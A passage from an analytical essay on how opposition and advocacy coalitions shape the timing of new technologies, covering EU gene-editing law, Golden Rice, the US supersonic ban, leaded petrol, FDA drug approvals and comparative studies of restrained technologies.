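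According to the European Commission, national governments asked for a study in 2019, the Commission published it in 2021 and proposed a law in 2023, and Parliament and the governments adopted the law on 17 June 2026. The law applies only from 17 July 2028, about ten years after the court's ruling, and until then the GM rules still cover these plants, even those with simple edits.

The law sorts plants by how breeders have changed them. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, growers can treat them like ordinary crops. More heavily altered plants go into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Parliament insisted on keeping weedkiller-tolerant and insecticide-producing plants out of category 1, according to its statement, reprinted in Europe Sun. In *Update on Gene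 Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti count these exclusions among the reform's limitations, along with the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microorganisms.

The law changes the default for category 1 plants but leaves the dispute over older GM crops where it was, as both camps recognise. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), from an organisation that promotes biotech crops, reports that 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the result after more than eight years of negotiation. This alliance was much wider than the one behind GM maize, which seed companies had been nearly alone in wanting to plant. GMWatch's *Review 606*, by a group that campaigns against GM food, concedes that industry won on the new methods but notes that it could not roll back the restrictions on existing GM crops. Supporters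 ended the stalemate for the less contested plants by separating them from the rest, and one of their concessions was to exclude weedkiller-tolerant plants.

### Golden Rice

European consumers lost little when their governments blocked GM crops. The stakes were higher for Golden Rice, which was designed for poor people who eat little besides rice and lack vitamin A. The body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the grain. By 1999 researchers had inserted two genes that made the grain produce beta-carotene too, which turns the grain yellow. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

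Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated India's losses from the delay. They measured health losses in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Vitamin A deficiency caused about 2.3 million DALYs a year in India. In the pessimistic scenario they took from earlier research, Golden Rice would have prevented about 204,000 of these a year, or 9 per cent.

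The estimate assumes that India could have introduced Golden Rice in 2002 and compares this with introduction in 2012. Losing 204,000 life-years a year for ten years comes to 2.04 million. Discounting later years at 3 per cent lowers the loss to 1.42 million, the main result. This figure counts years of healthy life, so it is much larger than the number of deaths.

Wesseler and Zilberman then asked how much a government would have to fear the rice for waiting to make sense. They valued a DALY at only $500, which made introduction in 2002 worth $2.76 billion after costs. In their model the government also fears an extra, irreversible cost. It does not know whether the fear is justified, but expects to find out. Waiting is rational if the feared cost exceeds

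G* = N × [μ + (1 − q)h] / (μ + h),

where N is the $2.76 billion, μ the discount rate, q the chance that the fear is unfounded and h the yearly rate at which an answer might arrive. With μ at about 0.03, q at 0.5 and h at 0.1, meaning an answer after ten years on average, the fraction is 0.61. The feared cost must then be at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over ten years. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this as an indicator of the opposition's economic power.

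The $199 million is the cost that would make the delay rational if Indian officials reasoned as the model assumes. Nobody observed them weighing such a cost, and the figure would also include the effects of any other cause of delay, such as slow breeding or bureaucratic inertia. The model is more useful for understanding opponents' tactics. When the government expects an answer in ten years, a dollar of feared cost counts as much as $1.63 of ordinary cost. When it expects an answer in one year, that dollar counts as much as $1.94, because little is lost by such a short wait. Opponents therefore gain most by raising a new concern just before a decision, whether or not the concern is sound.

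Critics, including the anthropologist Glenn Stone, objected that the rice was not ready in 2002. The first version contained only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, against up to 35 in later ones, and a later version yielded less than the ordinary variety in International Rice Research Institute trials in the Philippines. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice*, defending 2002 as the date experienced breeders had expected. They blamed regulation for much of the technical delay. Because regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, developers had to choose one and cross it into local varieties step by step, although testing many in parallel would have been faster.

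Their reply explains part of the delay but does not show that a good product existed in 2002. Each year in which the rice was not ready removes 204,000 life-years from the undiscounted total. If breeders would have needed until 2008 even under light rules, the loss by 2012 would be about 800,000 life-years, which is still very large.

Greenpeace and others also argued that supplements, fortified food and better diets could do the same job. Wesseler and Zilberman answered that these had been available for years without ending vitamin A deficiency in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and that Golden Rice would be cheaper. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it at scale. One of the trials they relied on found that the rice gave Chinese children vitamin A as effectively as pure beta-carotene in oil. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 over problems with the parents' consent, not doubts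 about the measurements.

In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to permit commercial planting of Golden Rice, which regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already found safe to eat, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*. In October 2022 Greenpeace Southeast Asia and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the Supreme Court for a *writ of kalikasan*, an order that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court sent the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the permits for Golden Rice and an insect-resistant aubergine in April 2024. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, according to the Inquirer's *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops*.

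No experiment can supply full certainty, so the judgment turned a system of approval after testing into something close to a permanent ban on these two crops. Under the break-even rule, a test that can never finish is worth waiting for only if the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit in every year, but the court's standard ignores the benefit. The developer, the government's rice research institute PhilRice, appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the court was still reviewing the case.

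The Philippine stalemate covers only particular crops. Farmers there have grown insect-resistant GM maize since 2002, and ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, gained approval for commercial planting in April 2026. Opponents could challenge that permit on the same ground. The Golden Rice ruling probably does less harm in the Philippines than it would in India, because the Philippines had already reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means. But the ruling also keeps the rice out of the only country that was about to show whether it works when ordinary households eat it, and other governments would have learned from the result.

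### A speed limit that lasted too long

Some defaults last because nobody challenges them. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In the 1960s the American government paid to develop a supersonic airliner and tested public reaction by flying military jets over cities. Over six months in 1964, residents of Oklahoma City heard more than 1,200 booms, and about a quarter of those interviewed said they could not learn to live with them.

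*The Great Boomdoggle*, a historical study, divides the campaign against the supersonic airliner into three phases. Until 1966 the campaign depended largely on the Swedish aviation expert Bo Lundberg. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, then founded the Citizens' League Against the Sonic Boom, which began with nine members, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Protest Blossoms as Sonic Booms*. In 1970 a national coalition of environmental groups took the campaign to Congress, which cancelled the airliner in 1971. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land.

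The ban on supersonic flight over land was reasonable in 1973. In *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), its proposal to replace the ban, the FAA recalls that researchers had been unable to identify an acceptable level of boom and that nobody could reliably monitor or control one. The agency also said in 1973 that it aimed to protect people from booms rather than to limit speed itself, and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. But it wrote the rule as a speed limit, which would have banned those aircraft too.

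Between 1986 and 2020 the FAA tried several times to write rules for future supersonic aircraft. These efforts dealt mostly with noise around airports, and the agency withdrew one proposal in 1994 for lack of research. The ban on supersonic flight over land stayed in place throughout. By then this was hardly a stalemate, because the environmental groups had won and no manufacturer had an aircraft ready that would justify reopening the dispute.

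The economist Eli Dourado, in *50 years of silence*, argues that the ban caused that absence by ruling out small supersonic aircraft on short overland routes, so companies never built the successive models that might have taught them to make quieter ones. The argument has some force, since a default ban on a product also removes the reason to develop a safer version. But supersonic flight over the oceans stayed legal, and Concorde, the British and French airliner, flew there from 1976 to 2003 without creating a market for successors. NASA lists economic and environmental problems first among the reasons for Concorde's demise. The ban shrank a market that high fuel costs had already made small.

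The evidence that could justify changing the ban arrived late. About 15 years ago, NASA tests showed that when an aircraft flies at the right altitude and speed in the right weather, the atmosphere bends its boom upwards before it reaches the ground. The manufacturer Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban, and in the summer of 2026 the agency proposed replacing it with a limit on the boom's extra pressure at the surface of 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was nearly 20 times stronger. The order gives the FAA until June 2027 to finish its noise standards, and the ban stays in force until a final rule replaces it.

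The environmental groups Earthjustice and the Sierra Club asked the FAA to keep the ban, citing booms and climate emissions. The limit addresses most of the concern about booms if the FAA enforces it, though pilots will need accurate weather data to stay within it. It does nothing about emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2018 that new supersonic airliners would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary ones. A speed ban would be a poor way to regulate fuel use, as it was for noise. The years of delay since the technique became available have done the public little harm, since they mainly affected people rich enough to pay for a faster flight. A noise limit in 1973 would have avoided even that harm, but the FAA did not know what level to set.

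### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol, by contrast, needed no legal approval before it could be sold. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead prevented knocking, in which petrol explodes too early in the cylinder, wasting fuel and damaging the engine. The compound went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923, although doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison. A blend of petrol and alcohol also prevented knocking, but General Motors could not patent alcohol.

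Workers were the first people harmed by tetraethyl lead, the compound added to petrol. In October 1924 five men died and more than thirty fell ill after exposure to it at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and others died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. New York City and several other places stopped sales of leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, then published reassuring results from a study that exposed animals to the exhaust. General Motors had paid for the study and had the right to approve the text before publication.

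The main critics of leaded petrol were a few academics, including Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial poisons. A small labour group, the Workers' Health Bureau, supported them, but the critics had no mass membership, no allies in Congress and no agency with the power to stop sales. They feared mainly that exhaust would slowly poison people in the streets, and worried less about refinery workers, whom employers could protect. Henderson predicted in 1925 that the harm would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed.

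In May 1925 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, called a one-day conference on leaded petrol. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the lead additive, suspended sales while a committee of experts investigated. The committee had about seven months, and its researchers examined 252 men in Ohio, many of them drivers and garage workers. They found no clear cases of lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use over a longer time might produce different results and urged Congress to pay for further research.

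Congress did not, and sales resumed that year. The committee had asked for what the break-even rule recommends when harm is slow to appear, but the default allowed sales to continue in the meantime. For the next four decades most research on lead in the body came from Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati scientist whose laboratory depended on money from Ethyl and its partners. Kehoe held that people naturally carried some lead and that small amounts did no harm, and he demanded that critics prove otherwise. By the late 1930s about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

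The case against leaded petrol grew when researchers outside the industry began studying lead. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman showed that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By then leaded petrol also faced organised opposition. The Clean Air Act of 1970 had given the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over fuel additives, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued to make the agency use it.

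Support from carmakers may have mattered as much. They needed catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust, and lead ruins converters, so from the 1975 models onwards most new cars ran on unleaded petrol. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now had a reason to oppose lead. The EPA ordered a gradual reduction of lead in 1973, and Ethyl sued. A federal appeals court upheld the agency in 1976, ruling that it could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm. The ruling relieved critics of having to prove damage first, as a pre-market test would have done in 1923.

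The EPA cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by more than 90 per cent in the mid-1980s, and a complete ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990, mostly because of the change in petrol. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated that year that the worldwide end of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

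It took about 50 years to establish that leaded petrol was harmful and another 20 to remove it. This lag has a large effect in the break-even example, where the yearly benefit is 10 and the yearly damage is 60. If an official in 1925 had thought serious harm only 2 per cent likely, but expected it to take 70 years to detect and remove, the expected harm would have been 0.02 × 60 × 70 = 84. Each year's delay would have given up an expected benefit of 9.8, so even a wait of eight years would have been worthwhile. Discounting the future at 4 per cent a year cuts this to about three years, still five times as long as the committee had.

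A three-year study in the 1920s might have missed subtle damage to children's intelligence, which researchers could not then measure well. But it could have tracked whether lead built up in street dust and in people's bodies, the warning sign Henderson had described. Officials could not have known the delay would reach 70 years, but Henderson had told them it would be long.

Even if critics of leaded petrol had been as well organised as the industry in 1926, a deadlock between the two sides would still have left it on sale, and the critics would have needed a new law to stop it. Local bans show that stopping sales was possible for a while, but New York City lifted its ban in 1928.

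The table sets out the cases by default rule, balance of coalitions and timing error.

| Technology | Default rule | Balance of coalitions | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing GM crops in the EU | Forbidden until approved | Broad opposition, seed companies with few allies | Too late for insect-resistant maize, unclear for weedkiller-tolerant crops |
| GM animal feed in the EU | Forbidden until approved, but the Commission can approve when governments deadlock | Opponents matched by livestock farmers and exporting countries | Small since 2004 |
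| Simple gene edits in the EU | Under GM rules from 2018, lighter rules from 2028 | Opponents outweighed by a wide farming and food alliance | Probably several years too late |
| Golden Rice in the Philippines | Forbidden until approved, and courts can revoke approval | Campaigners with access to the courts against a public research institute | Probably too late, by a disputed amount |
| Supersonic flight over the United States | Forbidden above the speed of sound | Strong opposition until 1973, little pressure from either side for decades afterwards | Right at first, revised too late, at low cost |
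| Leaded petrol in the United States | Allowed until restricted | Large companies against a few scientists until about 1970 | Far too early, with about 50 years before limits began |

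## Organised pressure to deploy sooner: patients and drug approval

Few people outside the seed companies minded waiting for GM maize, but people waiting for a medicine may be dying. Since the 1980s, some patients have organised to press the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines in the United States, to decide sooner. The agency tends to be cautious because it gets more blame for approving a harmful drug than for approving a good one late.

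### What AIDS activists won

Since 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, companies have had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. By the late 1980s testing commonly took eight to ten years, while most people with AIDS died within about two years of diagnosis.

The break-even rule supports their impatience. In the earlier example, a product with a 20 per cent chance of being harmful justified a three-year wait. Suppose the product is instead a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment. Its yearly benefit if safe might be 40 instead of 10. Its yearly damage if harmful might be 15 instead of 60, since the patients have less to lose. The break-even delay is then (0.2 × 15 × 2) / (0.8 × 40) years, or about ten weeks.

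The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) formed in New York in 1987. In October 1988, at least a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), by the Washington public broadcaster WETA, describes a handbook of more than forty pages that taught protesters the approval process and the relevant law. ACT UP said it wanted the FDA to keep checking safety and efficacy, but "to do it quicker".

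The FDA had already begun to give way. A 1987 rule let patients with life-threatening illnesses take some experimental drugs outside clinical trials, though by July 1988 the agency had granted only one of four such requests for AIDS drugs, according to *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution* (Grossman, 2016). That month the agency let patients import small amounts of unapproved medicines, and later in 1988 it introduced a "fast track" for urgent drugs. Under the "parallel track", which activists designed, companies gave unproven drugs free to people who could not join a trial. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as a blood test result that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, if the company promises to prove the benefit afterwards.

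*Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, a history of American AIDS policy, credits activists with speeding up approval by two years or more. But they had help from Reagan administration officials who wanted less regulation generally, and the FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in March 1987, the month of ACT UP's first protest. At an anniversary event reported in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, former FDA commissioner David Kessler seemed to suggest that the agency would have approved the later drugs in due time anyway. Peter Staley, an ACT UP veteran, replied that Kessler had arrived in 1990, after many of the reforms. The two-year figure is uncertain, but the FDA seems unlikely to have created the parallel track on its own.

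Some activists soon had doubts about what they had won. In *Access versus Answers*, the activist Mark Harrington (1996) recalls that from 1989 about 16,000 people took the drug ddI through the parallel track. The FDA approved it in 1991 because it slightly raised patients' counts of an immune cell, and a trial confirmed a modest benefit a year later. Harrington thought a much larger trial would have given the answer in six months instead of three years. That assumes thousands of desperate people would have let chance decide whether they got the new drug, but he was right that information was lost, since hardly any of the 16,000 patients helped to show whether ddI worked.

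Roche, the manufacturer of the next drug, ddC, had one solid clinical study, in which twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The FDA approved ddC for use alongside AZT. Harrington writes that Roche never ran the follow-up studies it had promised. In 1993 a public trial found the combination no better than AZT alone for patients who had already taken AZT.

In June 1994 Harrington's organisation, the Treatment Action Group, and three allies asked the FDA not to invite an early application for Roche's next drug, saquinavir, which fewer than 300 patients had taken, all for less than six months. Other activists were furious, and Harrington says the group became the most unpopular AIDS organisation in the country. But Roche doubled one of its main trials to 3,000 patients. Abbott ran a trial that the activists had designed, in which all patients could take any existing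 drugs of the same older type and were randomly assigned to receive Abbott's ritonavir as well or not. In early 1996 the trial showed that ritonavir halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS, and the FDA approved the drug almost at once.

This is a clear case of policy-oriented learning within a coalition. The activists still wanted effective drugs quickly, but experience had changed their minds about how to get them. The ritonavir trial met both demands because it produced a result within months and patients could take part without giving up other treatment.

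### How pressure shortens a review

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offered a general explanation in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002). The FDA can hardly reverse an approval without damaging its reputation, since even a quick recall amounts to an admission of error. Each further month of review may turn up a hazard, so waiting always has some value to the agency, and the most at the start, when it knows least. Waiting also has a downside for the agency, which patients and journalists can increase by complaining. The FDA should approve a drug when the value of another month's information no longer outweighs the harm to the agency from another month's complaints.

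Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that the first extra month of review is worth 20 to the agency, and that each further month is worth 10 per cent less than the one before as reviewers run out of things to find. If each month of delay harms the agency by 4, it should approve the drug after about 15 months. If a patient group and some newspaper stories raise that harm to 8, it should approve the same drug after about nine months, even though the evidence at any given month is the same.

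Carpenter tested the idea on 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. After controlling for many clinical factors, he found shorter reviews where the richest organisation representing the disease had more money and where the disease received more press coverage. The number of groups also mattered, though not proportionally. Review times did not vary with which party held the presidency or Congress, or with the ideology of the committees that oversee the FDA. In the framework's terms, a well-funded coalition that stayed active did more to speed up a review than a change of government, the classic external shock.

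The result is a correlation, and a disease may have rich patient groups for reasons that also make its drugs easier to judge, such as years of well-funded research. But the theory does explain why, until at least 1992, the FDA took longer over later AIDS drugs than over AZT, although the later drugs were arguably better in many respects. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, observe that pressure and fundraising fell after the FDA approved AZT, because many patients now had something to take. Pressure of this kind therefore favours the first drug for a disease over later ones, even when the later ones are better.

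A cautious agency counts only part of the benefit that patients lose by waiting, and organised patients can make it count more. This improves the timing of approvals if groups complain roughly in proportion to what they lose by waiting. If their complaints depend on how much money they have, some drugs will be approved too early and others still too late.

### Approval deadlines and later safety problems

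Between 1980 and 1992 the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review a new drug. *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* (Olson, 2002) describes how AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies pressed for faster reviews. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers and the FDA commits to deadlines. The agency had to complete 90% of its reviews within six months for drugs that promised an important advance and within 12 months for others, cut to 10 months after 1997. If it missed the target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

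In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first examined how the deadlines affected the timing of approvals, using data on 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008. After the deadlines were introduced, an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the chance fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before 1992 there was no such rush in the sixth month.

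They then compared, among 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006, those the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at any other time. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Later event | Odds ratio for approval just before a deadline | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
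| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Company stopped selling some dosage forms | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If 2 per cent of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 6.9 would mean that about 12 per cent of drugs approved just before a deadline were also withdrawn for safety reasons. But withdrawals are rare, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

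Haste is only one possible cause. Reviewers may approve sound drugs early and put off doubtful ones until the deadline, in which case the doubtful ones would cause more problems even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and got similar results from matched groups of drugs, but they could not measure reviewers' private doubts. However, the comparison group included drugs that overran their deadlines, which were presumably among the hardest to judge. That group still had fewer problems, which is evidence against the idea that delayed doubtful drugs explain the difference.

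There is also some direct evidence of haste. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of too little time for debate, and the inspectors found a rush to finish drug labels at the end of reviews. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before a committee of outside experts. However, an earlier study of deadlines, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, needed corrected estimates within four months, according to Carpenter's list of publications.

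Other research supports the fees. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than whether companies provided it. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the fee programme had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs that the FDA later withdrew.

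These findings are compatible. Extra reviewers probably let the FDA do the same work in less time, which shortens the test without weakening it. But in the last weeks before a deadline with a large penalty, the agency gains more from deciding on time than from making a better decision a month later. Congress could have paid for the staff and set a milder penalty for missing deadlines, and the FDA began to relax its adherence to them in 2008. Patients who had asked for speed probably gained overall, but the rushed decisions also harmed them. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who lamented that "We have arrived in hell" because toxic drugs were reaching patients without rigorous evidence that they worked.

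### Elevidys

The most contested recent approvals are of drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them in early adulthood. Their families are among the best-organised patient advocates in the United States. In 2016 a senior FDA official, Janet Woodcock, overruled the agency's reviewers to approve Sarepta's Duchenne drug Exondys 51, and several reviewers left afterwards.

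Elevidys, also from Sarepta, is a gene therapy given as a single infusion. A modified virus carries instructions for a shortened version of the muscle protein that the boys lack. In June 2023 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds who could walk, because treated boys produced the shortened protein. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, had overruled reviewers who wanted to refuse approval. The trial meant to confirm the benefit then failed on its main measure, a score of how well boys moved after a year.

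Sarepta pointed to better results on secondary measures, such as how quickly a boy could stand up. Reviewers answered that these results could be due to chance. If a treatment does nothing and a trial tests five independent measures, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks positive is 23 per cent. BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, reported that three review teams and two senior officials recommended rejection. In June 2024 Marks overruled them too, and extended the approval to about 80 per cent of American patients, including older boys who could no longer walk. He argued that these boys would decline irreversibly while they waited years for something better.

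Two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and in June 2025 Sarepta stopped supplying it to boys who could not walk. In July, after it emerged that the company had not disclosed a patient's death in a trial of a related therapy, the FDA asked it to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused for three days, then complied. About a week later, according to another BioPharma Dive report, the agency let it resume supplying boys who could walk, and referred to the "important voice" of the Duchenne community. Conservative commentators were by then campaigning against Vinay Prasad, the official behind the halt, as Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta* (2025) describes. Prasad left the agency at the end of July and returned in August.

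In November 2025 the FDA withdrew approval for boys who cannot walk, added a boxed warning about liver failure and required Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year (FDA, 2025). The treatment remained approved only for the boys in whom the company had tested it most, which is close to what a cautious reviewer might have approved at first. The company had supplied it to boys who cannot walk for about a year before suspending those shipments.

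The families' case has some merit. In January 2026 Sarepta reported that three years after treatment, boys in the trial still moved better than they had at the start, while similar boys outside it had declined. However, the trial's placebo patients had received Elevidys after the first year, so researchers no longer had a randomly chosen untreated group for comparison. It would have been unfair to ask families to wait three years on a placebo, but the lack of that group leaves the most important question about the drug open, as the parallel track did with ddI.

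Urgency justified early access to AIDS drugs, but it is a weaker justification here. A patient can't undo an infusion the way he can stop taking a pill, and the immune reaction to the virus may prevent a boy from having a better gene therapy later. Under the break-even rule, that justifies a longer wait.

Elevidys is still on sale. Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta's new CEO Michael Severino faces critical milestones to prove growth* reports sales of $98 million in the second quarter of 2026. It also describes a study of whether an immune-suppressing drug can protect boys who cannot walk, with first results due in early 2027. The FDA must decide by the end of February 2027 on two older Sarepta drugs, Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, which have accelerated approval but failed the main test of their confirmatory trial.

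### Greatest benefit or best organisation

HIV drugs merited faster approval and HIV patients were very well organised, so we can't tell from this case which of these explains the speed. According to *A framework for assessing the impact of accelerated approval*, 30 HIV treatments received accelerated approval, all of them met the requirement for follow-up studies, and their surrogate endpoints predicted patients' health very well. Harrington's account of ddC suggests that the record looked much less clear-cut at the time.

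The quality of the surrogate measure probably explains more of the difference between HIV and Duchenne than patient pressure does. In HIV, a blood test predicts survival, so a short trial can provide most of the information of a long one. In Duchenne, the FDA's reviewers saw no proof that the protein Elevidys produces helps boys to move, so a short trial gave them less information. Families can push for an early decision for either disease, but it is safe only if researchers have found a reliable marker.

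Pressure for early access turned out less well in breast cancer. In the 1990s patients and their lawyers pressed American insurers to pay for very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* compares that campaign with AIDS activism and finds that early access did not necessarily bring patients the best outcomes. Tens of thousands of women had the treatment, and trials took longer to recruit because women could get it outside them. The main results, which arrived around 1999, showed that patients lived no longer than those given ordinary chemotherapy.

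Critics also ask whether patient groups speak for patients. *Drug Money* (2016), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, examined the groups the FDA consulted about renewing the user-fee programme. At least 39 of the 42 had received money from drug companies, and at least 15 had industry people on their boards. One of them, the National Health Council, got 77 per cent of its funding from industry. Its chief executive replied that patient groups held 11 of the 21 seats on its board and that it never spoke for companies. The FDA also held 70 negotiating sessions with the industry and only six meetings with the other groups.

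A patient group that takes company money can still be sincere in its demands. Parents of a boy with Duchenne want a treatment whoever pays for the conference, and a company has good reason to support people who already agree with it. But funding can change which groups are heard most. If reviews go faster where the richest patient group has more money, as Carpenter found, a company that makes a group richer may speed up reviews without ever lobbying the FDA. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues found no consistent sign that companies' own political influence shortened reviews, but their measures, such as lobbying budgets, would miss grants to patients' organisations.

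A better test of independence is whether a group will oppose a drug that its members might want and a company wants to sell, as the Treatment Action Group did with saquinavir. Doing so badly damaged the group's standing among fellow activists, and a group that relied on Roche for most of its budget would have risked much more. Patients who have neither a wealthy charity nor press coverage probably wait longest.

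## What comparisons across technologies can show

Historians write about AIDS drugs and American reactors partly because people fought over them for years. They rarely write about a dispute that ended after one public meeting, or a product that a company quietly dropped. This makes it hard to draw general conclusions about opposition from famous cases.

Judging whether opposition improved the timing of a technology requires knowing what would have happened without the opposition, which nobody can observe. Researchers have tried to get around this by collecting many cases, but they have reached different conclusions, largely because they chose their cases differently.

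### Conflict in 85 studies

The broadest collection covers policy conflict of all kinds. In *Can policy conflict be productive?*, Schröder and Wolf summarise their 2026 review of 85 empirical studies published between 2000 and 2024. Some studies linked conflict to lost trust, polarisation, people giving up on the process, and delays in carrying out policy. Others linked it to learning, new ideas, reformed institutions and attention to neglected issues. Conflict sometimes drew in people who had not taken part before.

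Results tended to be destructive where people mistrusted or demonised their opponents, officials avoided the conflict or excluded some of the parties, and institutions were rigid. They tended to be productive where people built trust, talked and shared information, and institutions could adapt. The dispute over gene splicing in Cambridge fits this pattern, as a citizens' board heard both sides and settled the matter in about seven months.

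The review is less helpful on timing. Schröder and Wolf count delay as destructive, but a delay that lets a useful test finish may be a conflict's best result. They count learning as productive, although a coalition can learn something untrue. Some of the conditions are also hard to separate from the results, since mistrust both causes bad conflicts and results from them. People who already trust each other may simply have milder disputes. Schröder and Ingold note in *A Reassessment of Conflict in the Policy Process* that no sound theory yet explains why conflict is sometimes productive.

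### Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, looked for technologies that people could have profited from but gave up because of possible harm to others. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading. It investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering (here, cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more that the group thought plausible but had not investigated, including airships and fracking.

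Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates the possible benefits of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a thousandth of that in cost. He thinks challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. He concludes that social norms can stop even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them, and that scientists have unusual influence at an early stage. Research on reflecting sunlight was close to taboo until the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006, and two years later the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

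Korzekwa also argues that blocking the use of a technology slows its improvement. Critics of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have also blocked small experiments that might show whether it is. Ford and Kendall, by contrast, pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to take its own test results seriously.

Korzekwa admits that he writes with more confidence than he feels. His main doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted to deploy these technologies sooner. A vaccine maker may gain little by selling the same doses a month earlier, even if society gains enormously, so its delay is weak evidence of restraint. Some of his causal claims are also too simple. He attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American reactors to safety oversight, but engineers who studied the cost records found many other causes, including bad planning and idle crews.

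*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) asks whether protest has ever restrained a technology. Harrison was responding to Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of AI at Microsoft, who had argued in a book that powerful technologies spread whatever people do. He chose six campaigns, against geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, GM crops and CFCs (refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer). He spent a few hours on each and estimated how much protest had raised the probability of a particular outcome. The table shows some of his estimates.

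| Result | Increase in probability due to protest |
|---|---|
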